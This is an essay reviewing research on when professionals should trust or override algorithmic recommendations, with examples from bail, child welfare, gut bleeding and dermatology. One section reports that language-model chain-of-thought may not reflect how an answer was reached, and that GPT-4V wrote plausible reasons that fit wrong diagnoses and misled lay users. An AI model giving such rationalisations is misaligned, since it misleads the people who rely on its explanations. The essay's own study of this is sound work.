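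They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling rather than the swinging cord.

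In another study, closer to the work of a judge or social worker, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, but his accent was the same in both versions, and their dislike of him had made it irritating. A caseworker who comes to dislike a parent could make the same mistake and honestly list the parent's manner among the reasons for concern.

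Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked to explain a decision often work out what would plausibly have caused it and give that as their reason. Someone choosing stockings might cite the knit or weave, which are plausible reasons for liking them, but not their place on a table. The best evidence they give is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants did. Similarly, any doctor could guess that a colleague who overrode a kidney alert would say the patient had tolerated the drug before. That reason may well be true and may justify the prescription, but it is poor evidence of what the colleague was thinking.

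The experiments do not prove that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that readers of the stocking study have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could correctly report comparing the weave and still not know why they preferred the pair on the right.

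More recent experiments also suggest that people have some insight into their own decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. For a typical participant, the correlation was 0.80 or higher for homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices were less accurate about the weights than the person who had made them.

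These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues showed people nine labelled attributes and asked about those nine, whereas no shopper thought of position as an attribute. A doctor weighing laboratory values on a screen is much like someone comparing rental homes, and can probably say which values mattered. We have less reason to believe a judge who says that a defendant's manner made no difference.

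### When the system has the better explanation

A nurse with only a worry is at a disadvantage against software that produces a paragraph of reasons, even though the paragraph may not describe how the software reached its answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss chain-of-thought, the text that a language model generates before its final answer. This text often improves the answer, but it does not always reflect the process that produced it, and users may see only a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that an explanation can win trust even if its content is random. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which goes too far if the reasons help people find mistakes.

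Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with the kinds of explanation current AI systems give, rather than with rule-based alerts. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary-care physicians to name skin diseases. Everyone received an AI diagnosis with a confidence level, and some also received a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

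A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to fit them, even when they were wrong, so its reasons were rationalisations in the strict sense. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other.

For the public, a written explanation made good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful:

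| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Diagnosis with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study.

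Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, but their low initial accuracy could also explain the result. Without help, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered it much. The researchers partly address this by comparing the physicians with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more on the same task.

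Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with an explanation and 25.8 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 with no AI.

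Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. When physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own, the share who were deferential rose most, by 19 percentage points, among those who received written explanations. But final accuracy was about the same in either order. The physicians had only photographs, not the histories and examinations that often prompt a doctor's unexplained concern.

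Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people resist bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. But in a radiology experiment by Spitzer and Hendriks (2026), physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and the reasoning helped them correct the model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar benefit on reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. People recovered from 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when it gave an explanation, compared with 27.5 per cent when it gave only an answer.

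The results may differ because explanations help when the reader can check them. A person answering a law-school question can compare each step with the passage, and a radiologist can look for the feature in the scan. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) fits this account, since explanations in that study made people rely more on wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations reduced that reliance. The respiratory-failure study fits less well, because trained clinicians should have been able to check the AI's reasons too.

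None of these experiments set an AI's written reasons against a concern that an expert could not explain. A physician with a definite diagnosis in mind can use it to dispute a bad explanation, but one who only senses that something is wrong cannot compare that sense with the explanation point by point. A colleague who hears both sides will hear reasons only for the AI's recommendation. Some experts in this position probably accept the recommendation when they should not, but the experiments do not show how many.

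Clinicians do not always need an explanation for a software alert. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them alerts about deteriorating patients. Two methods of explaining the same alert sometimes gave different factors. This did not much bother the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate, and they thought explanations would matter less as they became familiar with a tool. Every alert was correct, so the study cannot show whether a poor explanation would have warned them about a false one. But if a good record can justify relying on unexplained alerts, it is hard to see why an equally good record should not justify relying on a nurse's unexplained judgment.

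### Drawing tacit reasons out

A hospital that required a stated reason before acting on any concern would have ignored the neonatal nurses. Accepting any fluent reason would be no better, since the shoppers gave fluent reasons for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings. An expert's inability to explain a judgement is not in itself a good sign either. Kahneman's impressions of officer candidates were vivid and nearly worthless. It is therefore worth trying to find out what a hunch is based on before deciding how much to trust it.

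The neonatal study suggests asking about a particular case rather than a general rule. Yi and colleagues also used case-based interviews, in which physicians described a recent difficult case from first presentation to treatment. The interviewer can ask what the doctor expected to see but did not, since a missing sign is easy to leave out of an ordinary account. However, the doctor already knows how the case ended and may remember noticing what later proved important. Agreement between experts does not solve this problem, because they may have learned the same plausible story.

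Interviewers can reduce hindsight by asking for experts' reasoning while they are still deciding. Researchers in Allegheny County asked child-welfare workers to think aloud as they made decisions. Yi and colleagues propose giving physicians a case in segments and asking for their reasoning at each stage. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision and had already coached them in what to attend to. These methods help little when experts are unaware of the cue they are responding to. Xu and colleagues recommend asking experts to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer, which at least keeps the AI's explanation from getting mixed up with their own reasons.

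Researchers can also infer an expert's reasons from a series of decisions instead of an interview, as Morris and colleagues did with rental homes. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, with a weight for each of the test's 11 scales. Each equation described a policy that the clinician might not have been able to put into words. The equations were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians they modelled, because the clinicians applied their own policies inconsistently.

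Those clinicians had only the test scores to go on. An equation cannot include a cue that nobody has recorded, so if a nurse is responding to a baby's colour and the data contain only heart rate and temperature, her best judgements will look inconsistent. An interview may identify the missing cue, and the hospital can then record it and check whether it predicts infection. If she cannot say what the cue is, researchers can still test whether her decisions contain information that the data lack.

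## Testing whether departures improve decisions

Researchers can test whether an expert's unexplained judgements are good without asking the expert to explain them. Suppose two patients look identical in the records, and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If doctors consistently admit the one who needs hospital care in such pairs, they must be responding to something missing from the records, even if nobody can say what it is.

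### Decisions that contain extra information

Emergency doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help decide whether to admit a patient who is bleeding from the gut. It is an older points score, not AI, and combines nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,617 patients with gut bleeding at three hospitals. Doctors admitted 86 per cent of them, but only about 42 per cent needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital after being sent home.

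The score alone would arguably have done better than the doctors. Their decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent, and would have included 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors.

The researchers then tested whether the doctors knew anything that the nine characteristics did not cover. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine, and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs to see whether the number of mistakes changed. A swap changes that number only when the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and just one of them needed admission. In these pairs the doctors got either both patients right or both wrong, and the two results would be equally likely if the doctors had no extra information. There were 44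 such pairs, and the doctors got both patients right in 42 of them, which would almost never happen by chance.

The hypothesis that this result rules out is

*Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*

Here *X* stands for the recorded characteristics, *Ŷ* for the doctor's decision and *Y* for the patient's outcome. The formula means that once *X* is known, the decision gives no further information about the outcome.

Doctors can have information that the score lacks and still be less accurate. Alur and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the outcome depends on two factors, only one of which is recorded in the data. The algorithm weighs the recorded factor precisely. The expert notices both factors, but registers only whether each is high or low, and adds some random error. The lost detail and the error can outweigh the benefit of noticing the second factor. As an example of random error, they cite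 a study finding that juvenile-court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

The doctors' extra information was not necessarily tacit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score ignores whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can find that out by asking. The test would give too favourable a result if admission made an urgent procedure more likely, because some admissions would then appear necessary. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such effects, but they think the problem is small here because a separate specialist usually decided on procedures and the records showed which discharged patients came back.

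A hospital could use this test to defend its doctors' discretion in general, but not to show that a particular doctor was right about a particular patient. The test also does not show whether letting people override recommendations does more good than harm. That would require counting both the mistakes that overrides cause and the mistakes they prevent, and some of these leave no record.

### The missing outcome

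Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so judges seldom learn which of their detentions were needless. This also makes it hard for researchers to compare a judge with an algorithm, because the judge will have jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, and researchers can't observe how those people would have behaved.

Researchers cannot drop jailed defendants from the comparison. If judges are any good at spotting danger, the low-scoring defendants they jail are riskier than those they release, so leaving out the jailed defendants would make the algorithm look better than it is.

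*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how much the missing outcomes matter for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic American city. When the researchers assumed first that none of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, so it could hardly be estimated from the court records alone.

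### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a points score based on age, criminal history and current charges, so the results concern an older statistical tool, not current AI. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

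For each judge *j*, the researchers calculated

Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎

*M*ⱼ is the judge's misconduct rate, the share of the defendants the judge released who missed court or were rearrested before their case ended. *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm would have.

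Using the same release rate keeps one disagreement about values out of the comparison. A judge who thinks jail is especially harmful may release more people than the algorithm recommends. If that judge still releases them in order of their scores, the difference is zero, no matter how many recommendations the judge overrides.

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants, 16 of whom miss court or are rearrested. The misconduct rate among released defendants is 16/80 = 20 per cent. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, but the judge jailed ten of those and released ten higher-scoring defendants instead.

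| Defendants (invented numbers) | Judge's decision | Algorithm's decision | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with lower scores | Release | Release | 12, observed |
| 10 with lower scores | Detain | Release | Unknown |
| 10 with higher scores | Release | Detain | 4, observed |
| 10 with higher scores | Detain | Detain | Unknown, but not needed |

If none of the ten lower-scoring defendants in jail would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate would be 12/80 = 15 per cent. If all ten would have, it would be 22/80 = 27.5 per cent. The judge's rate of 20 per cent is between these figures, so either the judge or the algorithm could have chosen better.

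Other judges' decisions help researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges worked in shifts around the clock, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges effectively at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released every low-scoring defendant, their behavior would show how low-scoring defendants in general behave when released, including those whom stricter judges jailed.

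Where no judge is quite that lenient, the researchers extrapolate. Suppose that one colleague in the invented example releases 80 per cent of lower-scoring defendants and 16.5 per cent of those misbehave, while another releases 90 per cent and 17 per cent misbehave. A straight line through these two points reaches 17.5 per cent when everyone is released. That is the estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate, so

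Δ*M*ⱼ = 20 − 17.5 = 2.5 percentage points

At a rate of 17.5 per cent, 14 of the algorithm's 80 defendants would misbehave, two more than the 12 observed. Those two were therefore among the ten people the judge jailed. The judge released ten others, four of whom misbehaved. The judge was right to worry about two of the ten people jailed, but the departures did more harm than good overall.

Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to all 62 judges and repeated the exercise at different score cutoffs to match each judge's release rate. They also corrected for chance variation among judges who had heard few cases.

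### How the judges did

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They estimate that 69 per cent did worse than if they had picked at random whom to release.

The averages support the comparison with chance. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone, and releasing defendants at random would give about the same rate. Among the defendants whom judges actually released, the rate was 15.9 per cent. The city could therefore have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everybody, although total misconduct would have risen because more people would have been free to commit it.

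Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its abstract gives the same 90 and 10 per cent figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69 per cent figures come from the 2023 working paper. The 69 per cent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 100 per cent.

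The 90 per cent figure is more robust. Because it depends on the extrapolation, the researchers also tried extending the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share rose to 95 per cent.

Individual judges also performed fairly consistently. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. So the 10 per cent who beat the algorithm were probably not just lucky, although the estimates are too imprecise to identify them with confidence.

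### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill label is generous, since it would include a judge with an 80 per cent probability of doing worse. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges had rates 3.5 percentage points above it.

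High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges were high-skill either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be.

The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those inputs, much as Goldberg had fitted an equation to each clinician's diagnoses. The two models would have produced almost identical misconduct rates. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs, apparently because they used helpful information that the algorithm lacked.

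Judges in this court generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so their private information rarely came from a defendant's demeanour. The report contained details that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and any aggravating factors that the court's pretrial staff had noted. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

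Low-skill judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably fall.

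The researchers also asked 28 of the judges how much weight they gave 19 factors when deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill judges were more likely to stress mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less likely to stress demographic factors, mainly race. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, which Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to treat with caution. But the court records are consistent with the judges' answers. Among defendants with similar scores, low-skill judges set money bail without a report on what the defendant could afford about 10 points more often. High-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol.

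These conditions make the results harder to interpret. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some high-skill judges may have been better at preventing it than at predicting it. In the study, both skills would appear as better choices about whom to release. The public benefits either way, but a court that wanted to copy these judges would need to know whether to change whom it releases or what treatment and supervision it orders.

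### Aims the test does not measure

A judge might object that avoiding misconduct is not the only purpose of the decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains why this objection carries weight for many officials. Public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and discretion lets a judge or social worker balance them in light of a person's circumstances. If a study measures only one of those goals, it will count some reasonable decisions as mistakes. (Green is no champion of overrides, though, and argues that people mostly cannot do the job of correcting algorithms that governments assign them.)

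Angelova and colleagues answer that bail in this city has a single lawful purpose, and that judges' instructions explicitly allow them to consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked several other aims that judges might have had. In case judges tolerated missed court dates in order to prevent violence, they counted only violent offences and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

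A willingness to accept more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness does not explain the judges' poor results, because judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. About a third of judges did have smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in how they treated defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education or the severity of the charge, in case judges were favouring one of them. In each group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

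These checks are persuasive about the aims they cover, but they cannot cover every aim a judge might have. For example, a judge might release a single parent who has a slightly higher risk than a childless defendant, because jail would leave the parent's children without care. The comparison would count this choice as an error because it holds constant how many people a judge jails, not how much harm jail does them. Angelova and colleagues concede that if judges have unlawful aims, the study shows only that the judges fell short of their legal mandate, not that they predicted badly. Whether the judge was wrong to release the parent is therefore a legal question.

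The objection has more force in sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once, and Angelova and colleagues say their method is hard to apply there. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on risk scores in Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth can make reoffending more likely and still be a good reason for mercy, but a test that counted only new offences would classify that mercy as a mistake.

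### When the score is wrong

A fault in the Allegheny child-welfare tool allowed a different kind of test. For some time after the tool's launch in 2016, its database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about a family, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers later calculated the correct scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares both sets of scores with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

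Screeners investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was correct, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the tool. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which it should have been higher, and only around 30 per cent of the others. Among cases whose true score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

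Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The county investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those the tool marked by mistake. That nine-point drop is modest, though some of the families marked by mistake may have needed a visit for other reasons. At lower scores, overestimates had little clear effect on screeners' decisions.

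The same researchers reanalysed the data with regression models in 2022. This later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that workers had a slight tendency to defer to the tool when a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate. It still concludes that workers appropriately overrode wrong scores in most cases, and it finds that racial and economic disparities were smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

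The workers could look up the correct family history in the county's records, an advantage that bail judges often lack. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the 2020 paper raises the question of whether people hired later would do as well. The study shows that experts can catch a faulty calculation when they can see the underlying facts, but it does not show that they can improve on a correct one.

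Agreement with the corrected score also does not prove that a decision was right. The researchers found that, among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the underestimated ones that the county investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real problems. But caseworkers from the same agency decided who got services, and it is not known what investigators would have found in the homes they did not visit.

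### Other evidence from the field

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) also found that managers who often override recommendations end up with worse hires, as Angelova and colleagues report. But in the bail study, frequent overriders were no worse than other judges, so a high override rate may not indicate poor decisions in every workplace. Even within one company, the rate could mislead if some managers override often because they have harder jobs to fill.

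Studies of written medical guidelines, which are not AI, offer similar evidence. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Many physicians' choices were no better than random. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline does not suit them, or they may be overconfident.

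A decision may differ from a score without being a response to it. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate but put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different score bands, then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Showing an applicant's more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. The experiment cannot show whether the officers were right to give the scores so little weight, because there is no agreed measure of a correct admission.

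In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If people would have made the same decision without the tool, it is misleading to count their disagreements with it as corrections, whether good or bad.

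Researchers can test whether people and an algorithm work well together by randomising access to the algorithm and tracking the outcomes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this in a trial at a county child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child entering foster care. The score came from a regression model trained on past cases, and the teams could ignore it.

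Children whose cases were handled by teams with access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. These teams investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring families, but they visited more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. Using hospital records also reduced the problem of missing outcomes, because an injured child can appear in them whether or not the agency has visited the family.

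The trial directly tested the effect of giving teams the score, not the effect of departing from it. It was not legally or practically possible to include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have fared. They conclude that teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring families would not have helped. The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries, which comes directly from the randomised comparison.

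Their explanation is that the score estimated how much danger a child was in, while the teams also seem to have considered how much good another investigation would do. A family with a long history may score 19 but gain much less from one more visit than a lower-scoring family whose circumstances have just changed. The teams' notes suggest that the score also let them spend less effort looking up old records and more on what had changed.

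It is unclear why these social workers apparently added so much more than the bail judges did. Grimon and Mills point to the teams' access to information the algorithm lacked and to their habit of deciding as a group. The judges mostly decided alone, from a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. But the two studies also measured success differently. The bail study tested who better predicted misconduct, the outcome its algorithm was designed to predict. The child-protection trial measured injuries, although its algorithm predicted foster care.

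## When a practitioner should defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Studies of overrides show how well judges or social workers choose on average, but a doctor who disagrees with a system about one patient has to decide what to do before anyone knows the outcome. Philosophers and ethicists have proposed rules for this situation, mostly in medicine. Some would have the doctor defer to the system, others overrule it, and others call in a second doctor.

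### A small clot and a high risk of bleeding

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares these rules using an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Lung clots can kill up to 30 per cent of untreated patients, so doctors usually prescribe blood thinners. But a clot this small may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, which makes blood thinners riskier than usual.

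The hospital has used an AI system called PE-TER for more than five years, and it performs about as well as clinicians. It recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely, because the patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them.

Dr Parker accepts PE-TER's finding that there is a clot and disagrees only with its recommendation about what to do, so another look at the scan would not settle the disagreement.

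### Deferring to the system

A family doctor who cannot interpret an MRI scan should accept the opinion of a specialist who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if an AI system outperforms the specialist in the same respects, the specialist should accept its output for the same reason. They call this an epistemic obligation, a duty to follow the most reliable source. Other considerations can override it, such as a conflict with the patient's values or practical know-how that no system can encode. Pozzi and colleagues object that this view puts the burden of proof on the doctor and ranks tacit knowledge below the system's output from the start.

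However, Bjerring and Busch's argument is about future systems, which they assume are more accurate than any doctor and have more information. PE-TER meets neither condition, since it is only about as good as a clinician and Dr Parker has spoken to the patient. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think that she has no duty to defer.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, are more guarded, stressing that these algorithms bring trade-offs as well as benefits. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. If nobody can see how the algorithm reached its answer, it is hard to know how much weight to give it. They suggest that deferring to it would still seem reasonable, since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts.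 By this reasoning, Dr Parker could treat PE-TER like a panel of colleagues, whose opinion she should take seriously, but less so if they had never met the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues also say that people exaggerate how often AI outperforms doctors. This objection gets weaker as the systems improve. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. (Two of its authors are a venture capitalist and the head of a health-technology company.)

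There is good evidence for deferring when the task is diagnosis from images. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI system's answer. They initially disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its answer in 395 of these, and 96 per cent of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected its answer in the other 104 and were right only 33 times. Even the professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. If the clinicians had always deferred, they would have lost those 33 correct diagnoses and gained at most 71. But Dr Parker's decision leaves much more room for private information than naming a disease from an image does.

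### Overruling what the doctor cannot check

The case for overruling starts from the doctor's responsibility for the decision, which is hard to answer for if she cannot see the basis of the recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues connect this position with "meaningful human control", the idea from debates about autonomous weapons that people should remain in control of important decisions and therefore morally responsible for them. Several of the cardiologists and patients interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* thought that clinicians should always check an AI system's results and overrule them when necessary.

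Holm (2023) contrasts two views on whether a doctor may rely on an output she cannot explain. The Explanation View requires clinicians to have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output. The Validation View requires only that the system has met established standards of safety and reliability. Holm defends the Explanation View. If that view is right, Dr Parker should not act on PE-TER's recommendation unless she can get an explanation for it.

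Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can explain. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor should prescribe a drug that outperforms the alternatives even if its mechanism is unknown. They think an opaque AI system is different because, with a drug, the doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the trials and how they fared. But developers who test an AI system properly can publish the same kind of information about it. Good test results seem enough to give a recommendation some weight, even if they do not settle what the doctor should do.

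A doctor who overruled every recommendation she could not verify would also lose much of the system's value, because the recommendations that are easiest to verify are often those she would have reached herself. Pozzi and colleagues warn against unjustified overrides by citing the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. That system was not medical AI, and they acknowledge that researchers have barely studied similar harm in medicine.

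In the lung-clot case, overruling the system quickly leads Dr Parker to close monitoring. That may be the best choice, but the rule gives her no reason to think so, because any choice she preferred would have satisfied it. Pozzi and colleagues add that the rule excludes compromises, such as a short course of anticoagulant with a lower risk of bleeding. This objection seems unfair to the guidelines they quote, which mostly require that a clinician be able to override the system. A doctor with that power can also accept part of a recommendation. Their better criticism is that the guidelines do not explain when to use the power.

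### Asking a second doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) begin with a disagreement between two doctors who are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally competent and have the same evidence. Each doctor should therefore become less confident on learning that the other disagrees, and they can try to resolve the difference by exchanging reasons. If the second opinion comes from an AI system that gives no reasons, the doctor can neither confirm its answer nor explain what is wrong with it, but she still has to justify the final decision.

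Under the proposed "rule of disagreement", a doctor must get a second doctor's opinion if the system's diagnosis contradicts hers. If the two diagnoses agree, no further check is needed. This would save time where a second expert now routinely checks the first diagnosis, as in German breast-cancer screening.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the rule would improve accuracy. Suppose a doctor gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 80 per cent of the time and a system gets it right 90 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 2 per cent, so they will disagree in 26 per cent. If a second doctor, also right 80 per cent of the time, decides those cases, the share of correct diagnoses is

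0.72 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.928

Always overruling the system would give 80 per cent, and always deferring to it would give 90 per cent, so asking a colleague is best. That changes if the system is good enough. The rule gives a different result from deference only when the second doctor sides with the first, so it helps only if two doctors who agree are more reliable than the system. The break-even accuracy for the system is

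0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

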